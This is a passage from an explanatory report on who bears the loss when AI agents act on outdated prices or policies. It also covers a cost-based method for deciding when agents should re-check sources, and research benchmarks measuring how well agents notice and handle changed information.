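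B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected what its programmer, the director Maxime Boonen, had intended. The court therefore considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. This means that a firm that discovers a mistake and leaves its program running to profit from it can't rely on having been ignorant when it wrote the code.

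Two legal scholars, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The appeal court replied that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind. It asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. It accepted the trial judge's findings that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2, thought such trades unlikely, and knew nothing of Quoine's fault.

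The defence also failed because the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of their contracts with B2C2. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A month before the trades, Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website saying it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but this did not change its contract with B2C2, and the courts found that no term of that contract gave it the right to cancel.

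Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, though the court rejected B2C2's separate claim for breach of trust. The court was divided, with four judges, including Singapore's chief justice, in the majority, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

The court's test is difficult to apply to an agent built on a language model. The agent may respond to the same request with different actions, and its behaviour depends on the developer's training, the company's documents and the user's instructions, so there may be no single programmer whose knowledge explains the outcome. Superseded prices are also difficult because they usually look plausible. If a shop's agent sells boots for last month's €95 instead of €120, the buyer has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the shop would probably have to honour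 the price.

### What the statutes say about software and errors

Almost every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A company therefore can't escape a purchase merely by showing that nobody reviewed it.

Section 10 provides some relief, but only for errors that occur when one party transmits a record to another. The Vermont General Assembly's *Effect of change or error* is one state's version. If both parties agreed to use a security procedure to detect errors and only one of them used it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by using it. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's software can also avoid its effect if the software gave no opportunity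 to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from what was received. The contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern other errors.

These rules would help a shopper who typed 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. They help much less when a person's own agent orders goods under an old policy, because the person did not make the error and the Act treats the agent's acts as that person's own. Section 10 also does not help a company whose agent sends out last month's price if the price arrives as sent. Most errors caused by superseded information therefore fall under the ordinary law of mistake, with the difficulties that Quoine faced.

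The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The Model Law has no force until countries enact it, and the published version (UNCITRAL, 2025) includes a guide to enacting it. Like the US Act, it recognises contracts that software makes without human review. Article 6 extends this to contracts that draw on changing data, such as a market price.

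Article 7 attributes an agent's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This holds even if the outcome was unexpected. But attribution doesn't settle liability, and the guide leaves open any claim the user may have against the supplier of the system. The drafters considered a rule on how to determine what a party using such a system knew or intended, but left this to judges.

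Under article 8, an optional provision, the other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions are met: the company using the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. A buyer who got the boots for €95 would not meet the second condition because the price looks ordinary, but a buyer who got them for €1.20 should have known. Even then, a company that knew its agent was using stored prices might struggle to show that it could not have expected a wrong one.

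Article 8 applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and the guide mentions trading platforms whose rules allow them to reverse erroneous trades. Quoine might have been able to cancel B2C2's trades lawfully if its contract had included such a rule. Under Article 10, a company can't avoid the consequences of breaking the law merely because an automated system did it. A company whose agent refuses a refund that the law requires is still in breach, whichever version of the policy the agent had read.

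### Card disputes and insurance

Consumers who pay by card can dispute a charge without going to court, but the procedures assume that the merchant made an error or that somebody used the card without permission. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes purchases that are "authorized, delivered, and wrong", such as a non-refundable flight for the wrong weekend. The merchant supplied what the agent ordered, and the user had permitted the agent to buy. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, avoids part of the problem by requiring a person to approve every purchase. Under its terms, merchants remain responsible for delivery and returns, and existing card protections still apply.

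PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that shoppers' grounds for disputing an agent's purchase also depend on whether they used a credit or debit card. On the panel it covers, one New York enforcement attorney gave the opinion that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

In April 2026, American Express announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents. An executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would back both the customer and the merchant when the agent alone had made the mistake. Payments Dive reports that American Express described itself as the first among its peers to offer this. Relatively few people were using agents to buy things at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

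According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the cover is a future benefit that will apply only if the customer has authorised a registered agent and the agent has sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. In an interview with This Week in Fintech, the company gave the example of a customer who wants a flight once its price drops below a certain level.

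Such a record would expose some errors caused by old information. If the customer set a limit of €300 and the agent paid €340 because it relied on yesterday's fare, the record would show the mismatch. If the agent paid €290 believing the fare still included a suitcase, the record would show the error only if the customer had mentioned luggage. An open standard described in PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) could provide evidence of such errors, because it records the terms an agent accepted before a purchase.

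For losses outside such schemes, many people whose own AI agent errs currently have nobody who must repay them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, claims that this is true of all users, which is too sweeping, since Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. The article also describes researchers' proposal for an "Agentic Risk Standard", modelled on escrow, insurance and clearing houses, which would make money available before anybody had proved fault.

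Businesses may already have some insurance for AI agents without knowing it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from conventional policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). These policies neither expressly include nor exclude agents, which insurers call "silent" cover. The company sells insurance for agents, so it benefits if businesses worry about gaps in their existing cover.

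Some insurers have now added wording that expressly covers AI, while a standard form from January 2026 lets them exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A mistaken refund involves none of these, only a financial loss. Liability insurance also normally pays only when somebody else makes a claim against the business, and nobody will do so in the wholesaler example because the wholesaler charged too little. Even a policy that covered the business's own losses might not help if its excess, the part of each loss that the business must pay itself, applied separately to each €3.50 loss.

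### Who should pay

The company that deploys the agent is the natural first candidate to bear the loss. It chose to automate the task, decides which documents and payment systems the agent can use, and is best placed to notice a run of similar mistakes. Moffatt supports this, and UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its automated system's output. The company may reply that it supplied the current policy and the model used an old one anyway. Tests of agents' memory have found that this does happen. That is a good reason to let the company recover money from the developer, but the customer should not have to wait while the two argue.

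The argument for making the developer bear the loss is that it can fix a fault for every customer at once. A single shop has little influence over how a model chooses between two versions of a document. But the developer can't know that the shop changed its returns policy on 1 April unless the shop's systems provide that information. Rosanes describes a likely dispute in which the business blames the developer, and the developer answers that the business misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. A sensible division would make the developer responsible when the agent had the current rule but didn't apply it, and the business responsible when the agent never received the rule.

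Sometimes neither of them could easily have known about the change, because the outdated information came from a third party. The publisher of a price or policy learns of a change first, and correcting one page is usually less work than having every reader verify it. This is a strong reason to make a supplier paid to provide live data bear the loss, but a weak one when others copied the publisher's pages without asking. In the Buy for Me case, for example, the stationery seller had already deleted the products from her own shop. Making her pay would penalise her for an arrangement she never accepted.

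Some providers leave the loss with the user. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* (2026) reports that every provider that lets AI trade through a customer's brokerage account takes this position, although Finder is a comparison site that earns money from featured partners. The argument for this position is that users choose the agent, set its budget and may give it vague instructions. But approving a budget doesn't mean approving every term the agent accepts, and most users can't inspect the data behind a purchase. The argument is more persuasive for a trader who has chosen to take risks than for someone booking a family holiday.

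Wagman suggests assigning the loss in advance to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Wagman runs an AI company and so has a commercial interest in these rules, but the test suits superseded information well because the party responsible depends on where the old copy was. It would be the shop if the copy was a forgotten article in the shop's own files, and the supplier if it was in a supplier's feed that promised current prices.

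Applying the test requires a record of which version the agent read, when it read it and who supplied it. Without that record, the company that deployed the agent will usually have to compensate the customer and will have little evidence to help it recover the money from anyone else.

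## Deciding what to check again before acting

Rereading every source just before every action would prevent most of these losses, and that is often the right policy when a reading costs a fraction of a cent. But a supplier may limit requests, a contract clause may need a lawyer, and a colleague may take a day to answer. Somebody therefore has to decide, preferably before the agent runs, which facts need a re-check (a fresh reading of the authoritative source) and how old a copy the agent may use.

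Before acting, an agent should list every fact the action depends on, identify the authoritative source for each, estimate how often each fact changes, and compare the expected loss from using an outdated copy with the time and expense of checking again.

### Listing what the action depends on

Suppose an engineering firm's agent is about to pay €240 for a non-refundable flight so that an employee can visit a client. The purchase depends on the fare, the date of the meeting and the traveller's name as printed in the passport. These all affect the tool call that makes the payment, so the firm will find them by tracing each field's value to its source. The purchase also depends on the baggage allowance and the firm's fare limit, which appear in none of the fields. To find those, the firm has to ask what could make the booking wrong even if every field were right.

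Some dependencies are indirect. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) describes an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency work on a substation, which will cut power to the restaurant's district from 19:50. The notice names only the substation, so a search for news about the restaurant would miss it.

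One proposed remedy is to have a model write three to eight "watch conditions" when it makes a decision. These describe events that would stop the plan and name everything the plan depends on. In a test on 128 fictional decisions, half of which later news should have changed, matching the news against the text of each decision delivered 62% of the notices that mattered. Adding watch conditions raised this to 92%. Matching against every background fact on file delivered all of them, but also delivered 89 of 96 misleading notices, compared with 20 for watch conditions. Weaker models then tended to abandon plans that were still good, so listing too many dependencies can also cause mistakes.

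The task was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because each decision's file already contained the link to the substation or its equivalent. Still, a model that has just chosen a flight is well placed to draft a list of what the choice depends on, and a person who knows the business can then correct the list.

### How likely a copy is to be out of date

Suppose that changes to a fact arrive at random, at an average rate of r per hour, and that a recent change makes the next one neither more nor less likely. Divide the age of the copy, a, into n short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about ra/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − ra/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−ra), which gives:

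chance that a copy of age a is out of date = 1 − e^(−ra)

A fare that changes every six hours on average has a change rate (r) of 1/6 per hour. If the agent read it 30 minutes ago, its age (a) is 0.5 hours, so ra is 0.083 and the fare has about an 8% chance of being out of date.

A copy that a program refreshes on a schedule has no single age, since its age runs from zero up to the refresh interval, T. Averaging e^(−rt) over that interval gives the share of time for which the copy is current, (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). Therefore:

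share of time out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

If a rule changes twice a year and the copy is refreshed monthly, rT is 2/12, or 0.167, and the copy is out of date about 7.9% of the time. Each change goes unnoticed for half a month on average, so two changes would leave the copy out of date for roughly one month in twelve, or 8.3% of the time. The exact figure is slightly lower because two changes sometimes fall in the same month, and the rough estimate counts the overlap twice.

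Both results come from Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*. They studied search engines, which store copies of web pages whose owners don't announce changes. To test the assumption that pages change at random, they visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the prediction. According to the formula, refreshing a copy as often as its source changes keeps it current only 63% of the time, and reaching 80% takes slightly more than two refreshes per change.

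The rate has to be estimated from past changes. Four changes to a supplier's terms in two years suggest a rate of two a year, but a record with no changes doesn't justify a rate of zero. Cho and Garcia-Molina assumed one change a year for pages that didn't change during their four-month study, which was admittedly a guess. Because they visited pages daily, they also couldn't tell one change in a day from several. A firm that checks a supplier's terms once a month will undercount in the same way, so a version history is better evidence when the supplier keeps one.

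### Comparing the expected loss with the cost of a check

A re-check is worth making when the chance that the copy is out of date, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the cost of the check. For the flight, with invented but plausible figures:

| | Fare | Meeting date | Baggage allowance | Firm's fare limit | Traveller's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authoritative source** | Airline's booking system | Client | Airline's fare conditions | Finance department's policy | Passport |
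| **Average time between changes** | 6 hours | 60 days | 1 year | 2 years | 50 years |
| **Age of copy** | 30 minutes | 2 days | 30 days | 30 days | 1 year |
| **Chance it is out of date** | 8.0% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| **Loss if it is** | €30 | €240 | €45 | €20 | €80 |
| **Expected loss** | €2.40 | €7.90 | €3.60 | €0.80 | €1.60 |
| **Cost of a re-check** | €0.01 | €2.00 | €0.01 | €0.01 | €3.00 |

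The agent should check everything except the name, because checking the name would mean interrupting the traveller. The meeting date changes far less often than the fare, but it has the largest expected loss because a moved meeting wastes the whole ticket. Merimi and colleagues show that if facts change independently, their rates of change can be added. Here, each of the five copies has a small chance of being out of date, but the chance that at least one is out of date is about 23%.

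The same comparison gives a maximum age for each copy, which ordinary code around the model can enforce:

maximum age = −ln(1 − cost of check ÷ loss) ÷ r

If a check costs one cent, the agent should reread the fare when its copy is more than about seven seconds old. If a person had to look up the fare at a cost of €2.50, the age limit would be about 31 minutes. For a policy that covers many actions, the loss from an outdated copy should include every action the agent will take before it next reads the policy. The fare limit is worth only €0.80 on this booking, but one reading of the policy can protect forty bookings.

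A value can also change as soon as the agent has reread it. If the agent rereads the fare and then waits two hours for a manager's approval, there is a 28% chance that the fare has changed. This is the reason to check such values again at the final step.

Checking stored copies of facts in proportion to how often the facts change works badly. Cho and Garcia-Molina give the example of two web pages, one changing nine times a day and the other once, when only one refresh a day is possible. Refreshing the slower page gains a quarter of a day of freshness on average. Refreshing the faster one gains only 1/36 of a day, because the new copy soon goes out of date again. Using the change rates from their survey and an average of one refresh per page per month, they estimated that proportional refreshing would keep 12% of pages current, compared with 57% for refreshing every page equally often and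 62% for the best schedule.

Their goal was to keep a whole collection current on average, with every page equally important, but the agent needs the fare to be right only when it pays. A program can therefore store slow-changing facts, such as the firm's fare limit, and refresh them on a schedule, while the agent reads the fare live.

### Where the model fails

Many rules change on dates announced in advance. For these, it is better to store the next known change date with the copy, and treat the copy as expired on that day, than to rely on the formula. Suppose a tax rate changes every 1 January and 1 July. A copy read on 28 December is certainly out of date on 1 January, but the formula gives only a 2% chance of this, because the copy is four days old and the rate changes twice a year. No scheduled change happens between 2 January and 20 March, but the formula gives a copy of that age a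 34% chance of being out of date. The formula is needed only for changes that come without notice.

Changes also come in bursts, as Merimi and colleagues acknowledge. A fare that changes four times a day may change all four times within two hours of a competitor's price cut. During those hours it changes twice an hour on average, and a 30-minute-old copy has a 63% chance of being out of date instead of 8%. An agent can shorten the permitted age whenever it sees a change, then lengthen it again after a quiet period. Bursts can also affect several facts together. An airline that reorganises its fares may change the price and the baggage allowance on the same day, so summing the rates as if they were independent would be misleading.

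An average error rate doesn't show how errors cluster. Both worked cases came out near 8%. With 1,000 bookings a year at fares read 30 minutes earlier, about 80 would use old fares, scattered through the year. An agent that makes 100 filings a month under the rule would get about 95 wrong in an average year, but these errors would come in runs. In roughly one year in seven, the rule wouldn't change and every filing would be right. In another year, it might change the day after a refresh, and nearly 100 filings in a row would be wrong. A firm that could withstand scattered errors might not survive a month of identical ones, so it should also work out the worst run possible between refreshes and refresh often enough to withstand it.

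### Whether models notice that time has passed

A workflow could instead leave these decisions to the model, which would have to notice how much time has passed and judge how quickly a fact changes. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with 76 scenarios, ranging from regulations and archives that hardly change to stock markets that change within seconds. They produced 1,864 conversations, each ending with a question that depended on an earlier tool result. They made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, for a total of 5,592 cases.

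At least five people judged whether the agent in each case should call the tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on cases where people wanted a call and its accuracy on cases where they didn't, so guessing would score 50%.

The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. The timestamps mostly made models call tools more often, including when people thought the old answer was good enough. Stating the elapsed time, so that the model didn't have to calculate it, helped only a little more. Models also called tools more in longer conversations, which suggests that they may have treated the number of turns as a sign of how old the information was.

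A general reminder that time had passed made almost no difference. Detailed examples of when to call a tool substantially helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Further training on part of the data produced large gains in the open models tested. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark measures agreement with people's judgement, which can be wrong about how fast something changes. Even so, the small effect of timestamps is a reason not to rely on them alone.

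### Whether models question what they learned in training

Facts learned in training carry no record of when they were read, so an agent will look for a change only if it has some reason to expect one. Until the end of 2024, for example, a German tenant objecting to a termination on grounds of hardship had to do so in writing with a signature. Since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions about such amendments to German statutes. ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 performed far worse when they had to answer from memory about changes made after their training. Retrieving only the version in force on the date of the facts helped substantially. Web search helped less consistently, and on questions about older events it often led models to apply the newer law.

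More recent models with web search can usually find a change when asked about it. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight of them on deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026. One question asked directly whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March, was alive. A matching request asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword, without mentioning Hoare. The researchers used such a request only if the model, with search switched off, had recommended the person in all three attempts.

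With the providers' own search tools and low reasoning effort, models were a median of 40.5 percentage points less accurate about deaths on the indirect requests than on the direct questions. High effort reduced the gap to 27.5 points. For people who had left office, the gap was 18.7 points at low effort and 15.0 at high effort, perhaps because models treat office-holders as likely to change.

Most of the errors came from not searching. When all the models used the same search tool, at least three-quarters of the failures on requests involving deaths occurred without a relevant search in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68% of these requests at low effort and 23% at high effort, but it answered nearly 80% correctly when it searched at least twice. GPT-5.4 improved from 35.5% to 94.5% with higher effort, so raising the effort level can sometimes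 fix much of the problem, though it is more expensive. Both models now have newer versions.

Phukan and colleagues conclude that an agent should consider both how likely an assumption is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. The flight table uses essentially this calculation. For example, a person is unlikely to die in any given month, but inviting them to write a foreword is useless if they have.

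Their test scored recommendations, which a person could still question. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 238 simulated tasks in which models had to reconcile what they knew with the user's instructions and current observations, and conflicts they missed could carry through into tool calls. Past success can make this worse. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) silently changed the tools that agents used. Agents with experience of the old version copied their earlier calls, even when the tool's definition showed the change, and failed most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. Announcing the update barely helped the experienced agents.

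### Two checks for six memories

In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) let agents see the source records for at most two of six inherited notes. In the main scenario, the agent works for a fictional software company. According to one note, a discount raised new accounts by 31% but cut renewals by 12 points and is unsuitable for repeat use. On day 76, a competitor is undercutting the company, and the agent chooses which notes to check and says what it intends to do. On day 79, the competitor cuts its price again, and the agent must choose one of five actions, including the discount.

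In half of the episodes, a new record from day 68 had withdrawn the warning because the apparent fall in renewals was an analysis error. The same record approved the discount as a response to price competition. The note still carried the warning, but asking for its source would return both records, so one check was enough to discover the change.

The main run had 1,800 episodes, divided among three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. When the note stated the warning, agents asked for the warning's source in 181 of 900 episodes (20.1%). Choosing two notes at random would have reached that source 33% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, the share rose to 66.9%. Agents apparently treated the warning as settled, though the experiment doesn't establish why they passed over it. In one published episode, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited the warning as a reason to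 avoid the discount, then used both checks on notes that supported the plan it already preferred.

When the warning was out of date and agents chose their own two checks, 116 of 150 decisions (77.3%) followed the old version. All 32 agents that checked the warning's source acted on the current record, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. Nakayashiki then redirected one of the two checks to that source, regardless of what the agent had asked to check. The number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150.

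| Run | Correct with the agent's own checks | Correct with one check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Purchasing scenario, original | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Purchasing scenario, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Main scenario, conditions run in mixed order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

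The purchasing scenario concerned a supplier with an outdated record of late deliveries. The scenario's original text contained a contradictory deadline that discouraged some agents from switching supplier, so Nakayashiki ran it again with one sentence changed. In the main run, when the source confirmed the warning, redirecting a check increased correct decisions only from 149 to 150. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from the record's content. But redirection is useful only for diagnosis, because someone must know in advance which note is out of date.

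In the outdated-warning episodes of the main run, Claude Opus 5 never inspected the warning's source, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about three-quarters of them. Sonnet's share fell to 36% in a later run, and Nakayashiki couldn't explain the drop. Agents inspected the source in 5% of episodes when allowed one check, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. They evidently gave the warning low priority but didn't rule it out, so allowing more checks would solve much of the problem where checks take little effort.

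Agents also did better when a single sentence told them to give priority to notes that "state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions", without saying which note was out of date. Nakayashiki tested this sentence on six notes, three of which contained such limits. With two checks, agents selected the outdated note in 99.7% of episodes, up from 10.0%, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence telling them to prefer the oldest notes had no effect.

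The sentence helped agents find limits that mattered to the decision, but it did not show which limit had changed. An agent that checked two of the three limits at random would find the outdated one two times in three. When agents had only one check, the sentence raised the share of cases in which they checked the outdated limit from 0.3% to 43.7%. That is not far above the 33% expected from a random choice, and two of the six models did worse than chance.

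Nakayashiki also tried putting a freshness label beside every note, giving the date of its latest source record. Three of the six notes had newer records, but only one of those records withdrew the note's claim. Agents selected the outdated warning in 15.3% of episodes with the label and 19.3% without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the result is consistent with a slight benefit or a slight harm. Agents checked another recently updated note more often instead. An agent can learn from a date that something changed, but not whether the change affects the decision. The label may also have had less effect because agents read in their instructions that the archive would return the "original" record.

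These results come from a constructed scenario with six notes, scripted events and an artificial limit on checks. They don't show how often notes go out of date in real systems, and the same researcher ran all the replications. The outdated limit also applied to the most tempting action, so a rule that favoured relevant limits was bound to do well. A firm with thousands of notes might have dozens of relevant limits, most of them still valid. When Nakayashiki combined the one-sentence rule with dates and a preference for limits that had newer records, agents with a single check chose the right note 98.7% of the time. Only one note met both conditions, so the figure measures how well agents follow a precise instruction. In a larger store, somebody would still have to supply the dates and decide which limits are worth checking.

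## Keeping written policies current for an agent

An organisation that writes its own policies can supply those dates itself, because it knows about each change first. It can also update the agent's copy on the day a rule changes. But an update can be delayed before it reaches the agent. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe an agent that checked the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. The compliance team dropped an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. An automatic feed delivered the new policy, but a reviewer had not yet approved it for the agent's document store, so the agent kept demanding the extra step from those applicants.

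Internal auditors found the mistake, which the agent's own monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues describe the approval step inconsistently, as the cause of the delay in one place and as a remedy introduced after the failure in another. Either way, an approved policy can go out of date while its replacement waits for a signature. They propose giving priority to the dates set by the compliance team and having the agent send affected cases to a person while a newer version awaits approval. This keeps the approval step, but somebody has to handle those cases by hand. When a change comes with notice, approving the new text before its effective date takes less work.

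### A procedure for changing a policy

A planned change takes six steps:

1. Name one owner, who approves every change, and one authoritative source.
2. Record when the rule starts and stops applying, and whether those dates refer to the purchase, the request or some other event.
3. Link the new rule to the one it replaces, and state whether it replaces all or part of it.
4. Find every copy of the old rule, then remove it or mark it as replaced.
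5. Rerun the agent's tests, including cases on both sides of the change.
6. Release the new version to the agent, and record which version it uses from then on.

If a rule changes without notice, the owner should stop the agent from deciding affected cases until the sixth step is complete.

The shoe shop failed at the fourth step, because staff forgot the help-centre article. Had the shop kept a record for each rule, the change from 30 days to 14 might have looked like this:

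| Field | 30-day rule before the change | 30-day rule after the change | New 14-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record** | RET-1 | RET-1 | RET-2 |
| **Refund window** | 30 days | 30 days | 14 days |
| **First purchase date covered** | Shop's opening | Shop's opening | 1 April |
| **Last purchase date covered** | None set | 31 March | None set |
| **Last edited** | Previous year | 20 March | 20 March |
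| **Owner** | Head of customer service | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |
| **Authoritative source** | Returns page | Archived returns page | Returns page |
| **Replaces** | Nothing | Nothing | RET-1, for purchases from 1 April |
| **Replaced by** | Nothing | RET-2, for purchases from 1 April | Nothing |
| **Known copies** | Order emails, help-centre article | None | Order emails |
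| **Agent needs it until** | No date set | 30 April | No date set |

The list of known copies would have led staff to the article. People forget to add to such lists, so the shop should also search its files for "30 days" and similar wording.

The shop must not delete the 30-day record on 1 April, because a customer who bought sandals on 31 March can return them until 30 April. After 30 April, every March purchase is too old to return under either rule, and the shop can remove the record from the agent's search. It should still archive a copy for auditors, who may need to know which rule applied to a refund in April.

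Ordinary code, rather than the model, can then choose the record. In Guda and colleagues' design, a program discards unapproved policies, then those whose dates don't include the present. It picks the remaining policy with the highest version number, or passes the case to a person if none remains. The present date suits an identity check, which follows the rule in force today, but the shoe shop's program should use the purchase date.

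The identity-check agent also logged the document's number, the retrieval time and a hash of its text (a short code that changes if anyone edits the text). With such a log, the shop could list every refund its agent had decided under the forgotten article.

The links between old and new rules need particular care, because a partial set can be worse than none. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Four models reviewed answers that cited a standard, and saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new one. For 24 of the standards, the researchers deleted the link from the register of replacements, so it listed the old standard as still in force.

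| Model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete register added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models evidently relied on the register more than on the documents. When warned that the register might be incomplete, every model except Gemma again caught most of the outdated citations it had started to miss, but the models also went back to wrongly flagging standards that a newer one had only amended. When the register was correct, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have caught them all. A company with a complete set of links therefore gains little by asking a model whether a policy is current, and a company with gaps in its links may be falsely reassured.

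### How Context2Agent Bench tests maintenance

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan and colleagues, November 2026) provides detailed evidence on this kind of upkeep. In this benchmark, a coding model called the builder has to read a company's documents and internal chats and write a customer support agent from them, whereas most benchmarks give the agent finished instructions. The builder also gets a description of the ticketing system and a few ungraded example tickets. The finished agent can't open the original documents during the test, so it has only what the builder saved.

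The company then changes its policies, and the builder has to update the agent it already made. There are six stages: the first build and five updates. Between stages, new documents and chats arrive, and staff edit existing pages and move retired ones to an archive. Nobody gives the builder a list of these changes. Outdated drafts and casual messages with old figures stay among the files, as they would in a real company.

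| Setting | Documents and chats | Rules | Test tickets | Runs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Inference, a software company | 26, growing to 79 | 20, growing to 51 | 290 | 7 | 2,030 |
| Skyway Air, an airline | 10,398, growing to 10,684 | 21, growing to 32 | 311 | 36 | 11,196 |
| Redwood with altered documents | 22 to 60 in each of five versions | 17 | 67 | 7 | 2,345 |
| **Total** | | | **668** | **50** | **15,571** |

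Seven models served as builders, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, but only six were used in the airline setting. Every finished agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences in the results reflect what the builders had made. GPT-5.6 Sol also simulated the customers, who sent up to five messages and followed one of 14 patterns of behaviour. Some gave details only when asked, and others got a detail wrong and corrected it in the next message.

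A program scored each ticket from the records left at the end of the conversation and ignored how polite or persuasive the agent had been. A ticket passed only if it had the right category, team and labels, the agent had made every payment the customer was owed and no others, and the records the agent should have left alone were unchanged. Before release, the researchers confirmed that a scripted agent following the rules could pass every ticket, and that the scoring program rejected records to which they had deliberately added errors.

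A separate model looked for the cause of each failure by searching the agent's files for the rules that the ticket required. It could report that a rule was present only if it quoted the exact words. These judgements did not affect the pass rates.

### Compiled notes and raw documents

In the airline setting, each builder made six agents of different designs. Two used the original documents. One of these found passages through a search index, and the other used shell commands to list, search and open files. The other four used compiled material. Two of them had short linked notes, one with a search index and the other with shell commands. Another had a set of prompts and step-by-step workflows, and the last had a graph of facts and the links between them.

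| What the agent worked from | New rules | Unchanged rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Notes, with shell commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Prompts and workflows | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Raw documents, with shell commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Notes, with a search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Raw documents, with a search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

Agents reading raw documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on new ones, compared with 3 to 7 points worse for the compiled designs. All six designs faced the same tickets, so any extra difficulty in the tickets about changed rules can't explain why the drop was larger with raw documents. Devanathan and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the old playbooks, which stay beside the new ones in a raw collection, whereas a builder who updates a note overwrites the old rule.

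The search method mattered about as much. Replacing the search index with shell commands raised pass rates by roughly 9 to 10 points for both notes and raw documents. As a result, notes with an index scored 46% on changed rules, against 45% for raw documents with shell commands. An index returns isolated passages, while an agent that opens the file can see a heading such as "draft" or "archived" before relying on the text. A company that can't yet compile its documents could start by changing how the agent searches them.

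Compiling the documents into notes takes more work at first, but agents with notes cost less than half as much per ticket to run as agents with raw documents. For notes searched with shell commands, the savings covered the higher cost of building and updating them after roughly 80 tickets.

The note-writing guide that builders received is close to the maintenance procedure above. Each note covers one topic and names its source. The writer copies names and numbers exactly. When a source disagrees with an existing note, the writer decides which is current and says so in the note. After every change, the writer checks that no note still gives the old value, then removes or marks the notes that no longer apply.

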